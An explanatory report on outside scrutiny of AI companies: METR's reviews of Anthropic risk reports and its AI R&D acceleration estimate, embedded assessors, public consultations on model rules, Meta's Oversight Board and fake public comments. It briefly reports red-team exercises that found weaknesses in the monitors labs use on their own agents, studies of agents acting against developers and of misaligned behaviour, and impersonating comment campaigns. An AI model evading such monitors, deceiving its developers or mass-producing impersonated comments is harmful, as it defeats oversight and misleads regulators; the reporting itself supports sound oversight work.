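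In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR expected Anthropic to correct the report by disclosing the missing answer and adding the word "modest" to the description of the improvements that employees had been asked to imagine. METR's larger criticisms of the survey remained. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, such as its own tests of the model. It would probably have disagreed based on the report alone.

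In all three cases, the company improved an experiment or a document without changing its overall judgement of the risk. METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusions both times, so it had no reason to ask for a different decision. None of these reviews shows what a company would do if a reviewer thought it was about to release something dangerous.

Reviewers may have a better chance of changing safeguards by attacking them directly. METR's *Updates* describe two three-week exercises in 2026 in which outsiders tried to get past the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own AI agents, and found new weaknesses in both. A company's engineers can test such a finding themselves and have little reason to leave the weakness unrepaired, whereas an argument that a survey is badly worded is easier to dismiss.

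### Assessors inside the companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture.

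In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*, 2026). They are METR; Apollo Research, which tests models for deception; and Transluce and Goodfire, which study how models work internally.

These terms differ markedly from earlier ones. Until recently, Anthropic could veto METR's reviews. That included *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published on 20 October, which METR had agreed to under the old rules. Anthropic didn't use the veto or redact anything. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (OpenAI, 2025) includes extracts from OpenAI's contracts, which required outside testers to get written approval before publishing. After the gpt-oss review, OpenAI asked METR to remove a reference to how its final paper differed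 from an earlier draft. METR complied, though it says its conclusions didn't change.

| Arrangement | What outsiders get | What the company controls |
|---|---|---|
| METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports under the old terms | Internal versions of the reports, sometimes with further evidence and answers to questions | It could redact or veto a review |
| Full external review under Anthropic's policy | A nearly unredacted report and some answers to questions | It can keep confidential information out |
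| METR's team inside Anthropic | Access close to an employee's | It can require narrow redactions, but has no veto |
| Anthropic's other evaluators | Less access than METR | They have more limited rights to publish |
| OpenAI's outside testers in 2025 | Early models, some with fewer safeguards, and in some cases the models' written reasoning | It had to approve publications |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors in 2026 | Access within an agreed scope | It can redact confidential information and ask for a delay |

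Delaying publication of a finding can matter as much as redacting it. If an assessor finds a problem a week before a model's release and the company gets publication delayed by a month, the public learns of the problem three weeks after people have started using the model.

Google and Meta joined Anthropic and OpenAI in a smaller experiment, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The four companies let METR assess the danger that AI agents used inside the companies might act against their developers' wishes. The assessment covered one month, and METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. METR has also run a pilot with Amazon. A pilot like this can reveal a problem that exists at the time, but the reviewers won't be there when the company decides what to do about the next model. Google and Meta also signed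 the White House accord, which commits them to hiring outside auditors by the end of December.

### Anthropic's August report and its November threshold

The clearest test of these arrangements so far concerns how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. If AI has doubled the pace of progress, the company has crossed the threshold in its own policy and must get external review of heavily redacted reports on the models concerned. Anthropic has also promised to delay such models in some circumstances, for example if it has a clear lead over competitors and can't make a strong argument that catastrophic risks are contained.

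| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 August | METR staff begin an assessment at Anthropic |
| 14 August | Anthropic publishes its second risk report |
| September | Amodei warns that AI is increasingly building its successors and calls on the industry to slow down |
| 29 October | METR's staff finish their work at the company |
| 5 November | METR publishes its assessment and a review of the August report |
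| 10 November | Anthropic states that it has met its threshold |

In the public version of its August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It still rated the risk from automated research as low, though less confidently than in February, according to a security blogger's guide, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). METR also had the private version, which was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below 2, and that the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote there that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

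METR calculated from the private report that one of the company's main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly 2" would have informed readers better than "less than 2". Both are accurate, but they suggest opposite conclusions about a threshold set at 2. Someone who had read only the public version could not have made this criticism.

METR then made its own estimate. Over eleven weeks, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff interviewed around fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results. On a scale that combines many tests, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures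 from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

The interval extends well to either side of 2, so the data don't show whether Anthropic had crossed its "early warning threshold". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes only that the company had plausibly crossed the threshold when it wrote the August report, and agrees that the catastrophic risks from its models were low at the time. METR and Anthropic disagreed about the pace of progress, but METR did not accuse Anthropic of releasing a dangerous model.

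Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It attributed this to "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", rather than to what it had observed from current models. Under the policy, either observing or expecting a doubling is enough.

The order of events suggests that METR had some influence. Anthropic said publicly in August that it was below the threshold, METR disagreed after seeing its data, and Anthropic changed its position within a week. Anthropic must have known the findings before 5 November, since it had the right to redact them, so it may have had longer to reconsider than the dates suggest.

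But there are other good explanations. Anthropic already thought in August that it might have passed a factor of 2, and its models kept improving for three more months. In September, Amodei had called acceleration his first concern. METR and Anthropic were also looking at much of the same data, so they could have reached similar conclusions without either persuading the other. A company that sells shares to the public can be liable for misleading investors, so Anthropic's lawyers would have had reason to review its statements about AI progress, particularly after AP (2026) reported METR's finding to a national audience.

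Anthropic's stated reason doesn't settle the question either. The company based its decision on expected progress, while METR's main estimate measured past progress, so Anthropic didn't simply adopt METR's argument. It may have avoided doing so because accepting METR's view of the past would come close to admitting that the August report was wrong.

METR may well have affected when and how openly Anthropic acknowledged the acceleration, but the company would probably have crossed its own threshold soon anyway. Dated internal drafts would show whether it had planned the announcement before it saw METR's findings. The next risk report, due by mid-February 2027, will partly show what the announcement changes. Because Anthropic cited future models, it could still argue that none of its current models is "highly capable", in which case the duty to have the report reviewed wouldn't yet apply.

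### Can the public rely on these reviews?

The best argument for inviting outside experts in is that they find things nobody else can. METR discovered the missing survey answer and the difference between the two versions of the August report because Anthropic gave it confidential material. Someone who sends a comment to a regulator can only criticise what the regulator has published. METR's staff also know how to test AI models and can work quickly, as when they published the November assessment a week after finishing their work at the company.

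The main weakness of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is that readers have to take much of it on trust. It discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, and it provided a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they can't check whether it supports the conclusions. METR says that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, so another group of experts might have read it differently.

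Anthropic justified the redactions by saying that the information could accelerate other AI developers. That is a serious reason for anyone who fears a race between companies, since publishing the methods behind faster progress could make the race worse. But a company would also want to hide this information for commercial reasons, and an outsider can't tell which motive decided a particular redaction. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's review needed no redactions, but it drew only on the internal risk report, and reviewers with deeper access learn more that they can't disclose.

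In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the blogger SE Gyges (2026) answers no, because METR isn't independent enough, it has too few staff, and Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Those supervisors have legal authority, and a bank can't ask them to leave. METR has no such protection, so a company that disliked its findings could let the arrangement lapse.

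Gyges's argument about independence relies partly on METR's own disclosures. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to step aside under the rules for financial auditors. Anthropic's policy rules out reviewers with family members, partners or housemates at the company, but it doesn't mention friends or former colleagues. Few people can judge this kind of evidence, and many of them have spent their careers in the same small field, so stricter rules would leave even fewer reviewers.

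Money is less of a problem in METR's case. METR took no payment for the November assessment, though Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free. In August METR reported that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. It could therefore manage financially without a company's goodwill, but it would lose the access that much of its work depends on. OpenAI offers to pay its outside assessors regardless of what they find, and some decline. A small firm that accepted payment and had few other clients would have more reason to avoid upsetting OpenAI.

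Companies also take a risk when they share confidential material with outside experts, because it could leak. METR reported two security incidents in August 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's systems for weaknesses. METR believes they didn't reach any sensitive information. A company could reasonably ask for better security before it shares more, but it could also use security as an excuse to share less.

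These arrangements differ so much that, without a common measure, any company can claim that outsiders have audited it. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, and colleagues propose a measure in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). They define a frontier AI audit as a rigorous check of a company's safety and security claims by a third party with deep and secure access to non-public information, and they set out four levels of assurance. At the lowest level, auditors examine a particular system for a limited time, while at the highest they check the company continuously, using methods that should work even if it tries to deceive them. METR had deep access for its November assessment but depended on data and interviews that Anthropic provided, so the assessment was probably well short of the highest level.

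In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) doubts that the field is ready for audits. An accountant can check a company's books because there are agreed rules for keeping them. There is no settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and companies don't make standardised claims that an auditor could verify. Cotra would rather make the evidence public, so that many researchers can argue about it and develop standards. The November assessment supports this view, because it required expert judgement at almost every step. But Cotra's approach can't cover evidence that would help competitors or criminals. For that evidence, a reviewer with confidential access is better than no reviewer.

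### Researchers without an invitation

All of these reviewers were invited. A university researcher who thinks a risk report is wrong can publish a criticism, but has no right to see the hidden passages, question the staff or receive an answer. Anthropic's policy has a formal process for reporting possible breaches, but only employees can use it. The company also pays outsiders who find ways around its models' safeguards, but these payments don't help someone who objects to an argument.

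AI companies sometimes act even on criticism they didn't invite. After Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, readers pointed out two unclear passages, and the company revised both in April. One was the threshold for automated research, which could have meant doubling either the pace of AI progress or the productivity of researchers. Anthropic specified that it meant the pace of progress. The company wrote on its website that neither revision significantly changed the substance of the policy, though the policy's list of changes includes "some substantive changes" to this threshold. METR's later dispute with Anthropic centered on the same threshold, so a comment about wording can matter months afterwards.

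Researchers who test a company's models without permission risk losing their accounts or being threatened with a lawsuit, because companies' terms of service often forbid the methods they need, such as trying to make a model produce dangerous instructions. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and colleagues asked companies to promise not to take legal action against researchers or suspend their accounts for research done in good faith and disclosed responsibly. To keep criminals from posing as researchers, a company could let universities or other trusted bodies decide who qualifies for this protection.

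These promises would protect people who study models already on the market, but they wouldn't give anyone access to unreleased models or internal data. METR has separately proposed how independent researchers could investigate after an AI agent misbehaves, including what access they might need and how they should share their findings. Investigators would still need the company's consent unless a law required the company to give them access.

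## Does public consultation change the rules AI companies set for their models?

AI companies write rules for how their models should behave, such as when a chatbot should refuse a request or how it should discuss politics. Anthropic calls its rules for Claude a constitution, and OpenAI calls its own the Model Spec. People don't need confidential evidence to have a view on these rules, so companies can consult the public as well as invited experts.

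Two things would show that a consultation influenced a company's rules: a change to a named rule in a product people use, and an explanation from the company of which suggestions it rejected and why. The table applies this test to four consultations.

| Exercise | Who took part | What they did | Named rule changed | Rejections explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI (Anthropic, 2023) | About 1,000 US adults | Voted on rules for a chatbot and proposed their own | One | No |
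| Collective alignment (OpenAI, 2025) | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Ranked possible answers to sensitive prompts | At least one | Yes, for two proposals |
| Industry-Wide Forum (Stanford and six companies, 2025) | 503 people in the US and India | Discussed AI agents after reading briefings and hearing from experts | None announced | No |
| Dialogues on Claude's character (Anthropic, 2026) | Scholars, clergy and others from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups | Talked with Anthropic | None announced | No |

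### One rule from a thousand Americans

Anthropic ran Collective Constitutional AI with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that tests ways to involve the public in decisions about technology. They asked a sample of US adults, roughly representative in age, gender, income and geography, to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" According to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023), participants could vote on existing rules or add new ones on Polis, an online platform. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes how the researchers turned the results into a "public constitution" and trained a model on it.

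About half of the public constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own. The law professor Gilad Abiri notes in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (2026) that the public's version put more weight on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility. The model trained on the public's rules showed less bias on nine social dimensions than the one trained on Anthropic's, and did equally well on tests of language and reasoning. These tests, at least, gave Anthropic no technical reason to prefer its own rules.

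When Anthropic released its Claude 3 models in March 2024, it announced that it had added a principle encouraging respect for disability rights, and credited this research. But half of the public constitution differed from Anthropic's, and Anthropic did not explain rule by rule why it adopted this principle and left out others.

In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its short list of principles with a 79-page constitution. Abiri points out that the new document never refers to the experiment, and concludes that the company's product arm "ignored the evidence". The disability principle shows that this is too strong for the whole period. It is closer to the truth for 2026, though Anthropic could have drawn on the experiment without mentioning it. Under the new constitution, Claude is meant to treat religious, secular and political viewpoints with equal depth, which resembles the impartiality the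 public had asked for. But Anthropic could easily have arrived at that principle by itself, since it sells Claude to people of every political view.

The new constitution had some outside input. In the acknowledgements of *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) thank external reviewers for "valuable contributions and feedback", but don't specify what the reviewers changed.

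### How OpenAI turned rankings into a rule

OpenAI began by experimenting with ways to consult the public. In 2023 it offered ten grants of $100,000 to teams testing democratic ways to set rules for AI, and said the results wouldn't bind it. That June, the Collective Intelligence Project ran a pilot with OpenAI in which members of the US public ranked the risks of AI. According to OpenAI's *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence*, the organisers hoped the ranking would inform how companies test models and decide when to release them. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* reports that the company was running pilot studies with around 1,000 people by February 2025.

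The larger study that followed is the best documented. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) sets out the procedure:

1. Each participant read between five and 20 prompts on subjects where people disagree, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained the ranking.
2. An AI model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec.
3. Where the two rankings differed most, a researcher proposed changes to the Spec. An AI system separately did the same.
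4. OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which proposals to adopt.

The participants and the AI model agreed about 80% of the time, though if OpenAI compared the answers in pairs, a random ranking would have agreed half the time. OpenAI also acknowledges that it had trained the model on human preference data. The model may therefore have agreed with people partly because it had learned what people like, regardless of what the Spec said.

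Most of the disagreement concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. One change OpenAI adopted was about political persuasion. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) reproduces the old and new versions of the rule. The old rule allowed "general persuasive political content" that didn't exploit the characteristics of a particular person or group. The new rule allows political content written for "an unspecified or broad audience" and adds that the topic, politician or party makes no difference.

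OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* credit the exercise with several improvements in the September 2025 update, and the new wording appeared in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) the following month. No other exercise in the table is as fully documented. OpenAI released the participants' answers, the old and new wording, and a dated rule.

The change was small. OpenAI separates clarifications, which fit the Spec's existing principles, from changes of principle, and LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) lists this change as a clarification. It could still matter to someone who asks ChatGPT for a speech supporting a particular candidate, because the Spec now gives the model less reason to refuse. But the same passage of the Spec notes that OpenAI's usage policies forbid political campaigning, and many people would want such a speech for that purpose.

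A new rule also doesn't guarantee new behaviour. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says the Spec usually describes how OpenAI expects its models to behave up to three months ahead, and training can lag behind it. Showing that the consultation changed what users get would require testing models from before and after the update on the same political requests.

OpenAI also explained why it rejected two changes. Many participants wanted more political content tailored to particular people, but OpenAI declined because of the danger of targeting individuals on a huge scale. It was probably right to do so, and a high adoption rate would not have made the consultation better. Someone ranking four versions of one letter has no reason to consider what would happen if a campaign ordered a million of them, and OpenAI admits that it didn't design the study to make people consider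 such effects.

The other proposal OpenAI refused was to allow erotica for consenting adults, which a large share of participants supported. OpenAI agreed in principle but said in August 2025 that it needed more research and better safeguards. Less than two months later, in October, it announced that it would allow erotica. Many people objected, and chief executive Sam Altman replied that OpenAI was not the "moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*, 2025). By March 2026 the company was backing away from the plan. Axios' *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means* (2026) attributes this to technical problems, including trouble removing references to incest and bestiality, and to a new focus on business customers. It also notes that the October announcement came amid reports that people were spending less time on ChatGPT.

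OpenAI changed its position twice in about five months with no new consultation in between. The survey may have made the October announcement easier to defend, but commercial and technical reasons explain the timing of both changes much better than the survey does.

The release notes for later updates to the Spec, in October and December 2025 and August 2026, don't mention the collective alignment work, though OpenAI said in March 2026 that it was still investing in that work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the newest version with the old one in November and found them similar in philosophy and practice, so the public has not caused any large revision since.

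### Discussion without a rule to change

OpenAI's participants judged each answer in isolation. They could support erotica, for example, without having to consider children's safety or users' emotional dependence on a chatbot. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab uses deliberative polls, which are meant to correct this. A representative sample reads balanced briefing material, discusses it in small groups and questions experts. Organisers then measure the participants' opinions.

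Meta had already held forums with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, including one on generative AI in 2023. In November 2025 the lab ran its first Industry-Wide Forum with Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash. Participants discussed AI agents, which carry out tasks for their users. *People Shaping AI*, the lab's report, says that participants liked agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of using them for medical and financial ones. They became open to riskier uses if the agent protected their privacy or asked for approval before acting. They also preferred agents that ask users about cultural norms rather than assume them.

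This is the clearest case of a consultation with no documented effect. In its account, the lab doesn't name any rule or product that the six companies changed, or any suggestion that they rejected. Cohere's chief AI officer said the results underscored "the importance of our key focus areas", which means the public had endorsed what Cohere was already doing.

Even if one of the companies now required its agents to ask for approval, the forum might not be the reason. OpenAI, which wasn't one of the six, had already published a rule in September 2025 that its agents may act only within limits agreed with the user. A company could copy that rule from a competitor or adopt it to avoid complaints about unwanted purchases. The forum would have produced better evidence if each company had brought a draft rule and promised to publish its decision afterwards. The lab planned another round for 2026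 with more companies.

In 2026 Anthropic began holding conversations with invited scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists. Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* says only that these "might inform" Claude's constitution, its training and the tests Anthropic runs on it. But one discussion with scholars of neuroscience and character, about how a mentor can act as an external conscience, led to an experiment. Anthropic gave Claude a tool that returned a short reminder of its ethical commitments during a task. Claude often used it just before taking an important action. When Anthropic built the tool into Claude's decision process, misaligned behaviour fell markedly on several internal tests.

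Anthropic doesn't yet know whether the reminder helped or whether Claude just benefited from pausing, and the tool is an experiment, not a rule in a product. Still, the conversation with these scholars gave Anthropic an idea it could test, which a vote can't do. The scholars were useful because of what they knew, like the experts who review companies' safety reports, and a representative sample would have been no better at suggesting such an idea.

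### Meta's Oversight Board

The most developed system for outside input at a technology company is Meta's Oversight Board, which started work in 2020 and reviews Meta's decisions to remove posts or leave them up on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Dawn listed academics, media veterans and civil society figures among its members. Its cases now include AI-generated videos, but the board doesn't set the rules for Meta's own AI models.

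The Board's rulings on individual posts bind Meta, which must remove or restore the post as the Board directs. Its recommendations about Meta's rules, which affect billions of users, are not binding, and neither are its policy advisory opinions on general questions.

The Oversight Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* divides case rulings into standard, summary and expedited decisions. For a standard case, the Board publishes a description and invites comments from anyone, usually for about two weeks. In its ruling, it reports how many comments came from each region and summarises their main themes. It doesn't take comments on summary decisions, where Meta has already reversed itself, or on expedited ones, where there isn't time.

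Meta says the Oversight Board has received thousands of public comments. Summaries of these comments suggest that someone reads them, but they don't show whether a comment changed a ruling, because the Board doesn't publish drafts. In *Oversight Board recommendations*, Meta commits itself to answering each recommendation publicly within 60 days, but that commitment is to the Board. A commenter gets a reply from Meta only if the Board adopts their point as a recommendation.

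Meta's Oversight Board has a much stronger record on recommendations than any of the AI consultations. Turner (2026), in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, counts 326 recommendations that Meta had answered by the end of 2025. In its five-year report, the Board put the share that Meta had implemented at 75%, according to *Meta Oversight Board Marks Five Years, Will Review Account Decisions in 2026* (2025). Meta and the Board keep separate records, and the Board has a category for recommendations that published information shows Meta has implemented, so it doesn't have to rely entirely on Meta's own account.

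In the 75% figure, a clearer notice to users counts as much as a rewritten policy. Meta gives more detail in an appendix that sorts the recommendations it was tracking in the second half of 2025.

| Type of recommendation | Complete | In progress | Long term | No further updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 8 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Policy | 6 | 34 | 3 | 0 |
| Enforcement | 7 | 13 | 9 | 1 |

Meta had completed half of the transparency recommendations but only 14% of the policy ones. Meta may find it easier to publish information than to change its rules, or the policy recommendations may be newer. These 89 recommendations probably leave out most of those Meta had finished earlier, so the low totals don't contradict the 75% figure.

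Some recommendations have had measurable effects. The Board wanted Meta to tell users when it had removed their content because a government reported it as illegal. Turner reports that the share of users notified rose by 9% on Facebook and 16% on Instagram over one year. After the Board ruled on Iranian protest content, Instagram posts containing a slogan against Iran's supreme leader increased by 29%. Events in Iran could have caused some of that increase, while the notices depend only on Meta.

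Meta can still make its biggest decisions without the Oversight Board. In January 2025 it announced that it would replace its US fact-checkers with Community Notes, which let users add context to posts, and it loosened its rules on hateful speech. The Board later criticised Meta for acting hastily. Meta sought the Board's advice on expanding Community Notes to other countries only after it had decided to make the change in the US.

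The Board's role has nevertheless grown. MLex's *Meta’s account bans raise human-rights concerns, its Oversight Board says* (2026) reports that the Board issued its first ruling on permanent account bans in June 2026, calling for a fair appeals process and more consistency. OpenAI and Anthropic give outsiders no comparable power over their models' rules. Anyone at OpenAI may propose a change to the Model Spec, and staff from several departments approve it. When Anthropic published its constitution, Lawfare asked whether outside examiners would ever have "meaningful authority" to amend it.

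### Who chooses the question, and who decides?

Supporters of these exercises argue that recruited samples reach people who would never answer an open call for comments, and the evidence supports them. The copyright complaints that dominated the AI Action Plan consultation reveal little about the views of people who didn't write in. OpenAI's participants, by contrast, weren't mobilized by a campaign. Many of them supported erotica for adults, while the people who reacted publicly to OpenAI's announcement were often hostile. The two groups weren't judging quite the same thing, but a company that heard only from the second could have badly misjudged public opinion.

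Critics object that the company controls the rest of the process. OpenAI's staff chose the prompts and the possible answers, and participants never commented on the Spec as a whole. Participants also had to read English, and about a third lived in the United States. Anthropic consulted only Americans, although people use Claude in dozens of countries. OpenAI turned the rankings into proposals without asking participants whether it had understood their views correctly. It also warned that suggestions to change higher-authority rules were less likely to succeed.

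The choice of subject matters most. Anthropic asked for rules for a chatbot and OpenAI asked which answers people preferred, but neither asked how quickly it should build more powerful models. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, cites a poll in which 63% of Americans favoured pausing AI development and data centre construction until safeguards were in place. In another, 86% supported independent safety standards even if these slowed AI down. Those results depend on the pollsters' wording, just as OpenAI's depend on its prompts, but they concern decisions that companies and officials have been making in private. A consultation about a chatbot's answers can't influence those decisions.

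Abiri argues that even a well-run consultation wouldn't be enough. Anthropic has published a constitution describing what it wants Claude to value, but publishing it doesn't make the company accountable to the people it affects. Anthropic also decides which models the constitution covers. It told TIME that models for the US military wouldn't necessarily be trained on the same one, so a rule that the public won in a consultation might not apply where the stakes are highest. Abiri wants public institutions to hold this authority, and he proposes that citizens help draft the documents that companies must use in training. That would address the objection that companies keep control, but it would need a law, and he concedes that the right form is unsettled.

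Others think the immediate problem is that decision-makers don't see the evidence. In *Expanding the Visibility of Public Voice on AI*, Davies describes a research symposium in February 2026 with more than 90 presentations on involving affected communities in AI. He estimates that such work made up less than 1% of what delegates could have seen at the international AI summit in New Delhi a few days later. He proposes a casebook of public views and a space at conferences where delegates can meet members of the public. These would help officials and companies that have never run a consultation, but would have made little difference at Anthropic, where employees had helped run the 2023 experiment and co-written the paper about it.

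## What happens when AI writes and reads the submissions?

When writing took effort, an official could infer from a careful submission that its author cared enough to spend the time and probably knew the subject. Kinnard relied on the same inference when he took a comment's length as a sign of its quality. The inference is much weaker now that a language model can write a fluent ten-page letter in about a minute.

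Suppose a draft rule affects 1,000 people, and 100 of them know something useful to the agency. When a careful letter takes a day to write, 40 of those 100 send one, as do 10 of the other 900, so 80% of these letters come from people with something to add. Once a chatbot can do the writing, 60 of the 100 send a letter, as do 540 of the others. The agency now gets 60 useful letters instead of 40, but they make up only 10% of the total, and it can no longer use length and polish to find them.

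### The net neutrality comments of 2017

People flooded a public consultation with fake comments years before ChatGPT existed. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecommunications regulator, was planning to repeal its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites, or charging companies more for faster delivery. The FCC received more than 22 million comments, and the New York Attorney General later found that nearly 18 million of them were fake, as Arbel (2021) reported for the Associated Press.

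The industry group Broadband for America spent $4.2 million on a campaign that produced more than 8.5 million fake comments, according to The Republic's *NY AG*. That is about 50 cents each. Marketing companies lured people to websites with free gifts, then used their identities and made up their responses, the Attorney General said in a statement quoted in WBFO's *AG report millions of fake comments submitted during net neutrality repeal* (2021). Her office found no evidence that the internet providers were directly involved in the fraud or directly knew of it, according to Today's General Counsel's *AG Report* (2021).

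A 19-year-old college student also generated 7.7 million fake comments in favour of keeping the rules, almost as many as the industry campaign generated against them (the figure is from Government Technology's *How many 2017 public comments on net neutrality were fake?*).

The fake comments probably didn't cause the repeal, because the FCC's chairman already supported it. But they outnumbered genuine comments by more than four to one, which made the comments useless as a measure of public opinion.

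Language models would make this kind of fraud harder to detect because they can write 10,000 letters that make the same point in different words. A simple text search that finds copies of a form letter would miss them.

### The campaign against Southern California's heater rules

In June 2025 the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air quality for 17 million people around Los Angeles, voted on two rules meant to move buyers from gas furnaces and water heaters to electric ones. Manufacturers would have paid a fee on each gas appliance they sold. The agency estimated that the rules would prevent about 2,500 early deaths. Its board rejected them 7–5, then voted 7–4 to send them back to committee, according to CalMatters (2025).

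The agency had received more than 30,000 written comments. *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a Los Angeles Times investigation republished by Government Technology, found from public records that more than 20,000 comments opposing the rules came through CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered" platform for advocacy campaigns. An item on the board's agenda usually draws fewer than ten comments. Matt Klink, the consultant who hired CiviClick, is also a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of the region's gas utility. He did not answer the newspaper's questions about who paid.

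Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that staff became suspicious and wrote to 172 of the people named on the comments. Five replied, of whom two confirmed that they had sent a letter and three knew nothing about one. Even if those five were a random sample, the share of people who hadn't agreed to the use of their names could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. They weren't a random sample, because people whose names were misused may have been more likely to reply, or less likely if they took the agency's email for a scam. Some of the three may also have clicked a button on a campaign page and forgotten.

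Several messages under different names also came from the same CiviClick address, and one email thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule that his staff had written.

It is also unclear whether AI wrote any of the letters. CiviClick's chief executive denies using AI in this campaign, though he confirms that the company offers AI tools for personalising messages. The evidence of impersonation is therefore stronger than the evidence that AI wrote the letters, and impersonation would be wrong either way.

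Klink claimed in a sponsored article that the emails "made a massive difference in turning the tide", but he sells such campaigns. People inside the agency told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the board. The board was also under a lot of other pressure. Almost 40 local governments opposed the rules, and the US attorney in Los Angeles had threatened a legal challenge (Los Angeles Times' *SoCal air regulators vote to relax rules* (2025)). CalMatters attributed the decision mostly to worries about cost. The rules would have passed if two members had voted the other way, so even a small effect could have mattered, but nobody can separate the effect of the emails from that of the other pressures. Mass campaigns seem to have little direct influence on federal agencies, but local politicians who rarely get ten emails on a subject may be easier to sway.

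State lawmakers asked California's attorney general to investigate, according to CleanTechnica's *California lawmakers urge attorney general to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026). No formal investigation had begun when Takemura wrote in March 2026. By then, similar complaints had come from elsewhere. In the San Francisco Bay Area, at least ten people denied sending emails under their names that opposed air-quality rules. In North Carolina, two county commissioners replied to residents who had apparently written in support of a gas pipeline, and found that the residents didn't know what the commissioners were talking about.

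Bloomberg reported in June 2026 that automation and AI often helped produce the large volumes of comments on recent energy projects, and that some agencies were considering systems to screen out AI-generated comments (quoted in Political Wire, *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process*, 2026). The share that AI wrote is very hard to measure, because a letter a resident drafted with a chatbot can look just like one a campaign firm generated.

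### How officials use AI to read

Governments have begun to use language models to read what people send. The UK government runs hundreds of public consultations a year, and analysing one can take months and cost up to £100,000. Its Incubator for AI has built a tool called Consult, which looks for common topics across all the answers to a question and drafts a list of themes. Officials edit and approve the list, and a language model then assigns each answer to one or more of the themes. Officials can correct these assignments.

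Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025), in *Consult Evaluation*, tested the tool on a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures such as fillers. They scored each answer with a standard measure of agreement:

F1 = 2T / (2T + W + M)

T is the number of themes that both Consult and the human reviewer chose, W the number that only Consult chose, and M the number that only the reviewer chose. If Consult chose themes A and B and the reviewer chose A, B and C, the score is 4/5, or 0.8. The average score was 0.76, and reviewers left Consult's themes unchanged for 60% of answers. In an earlier test on other data, two human reviewers scored 0.81 against each other and chose identical themes 62% of the time.

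Consult therefore came close to human performance, though the test favored it. Reviewers saw Consult's answer before giving their own and typically spent 23 seconds on each response, so they may have accepted some doubtful choices.

The second large test used more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry. The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* reports as its headline result that Consult agreed with at least one of two groups of experts 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55% of the time. This comparison isn't fair, because Consult had two chances to match. A tool that matched each group 55% of the time, independently, would match at least one of them about 80% of the time. The F1 scores are a better guide and still favour Consult, at 0.79 and 0.82 against the two groups, compared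 with 0.74 between the groups.

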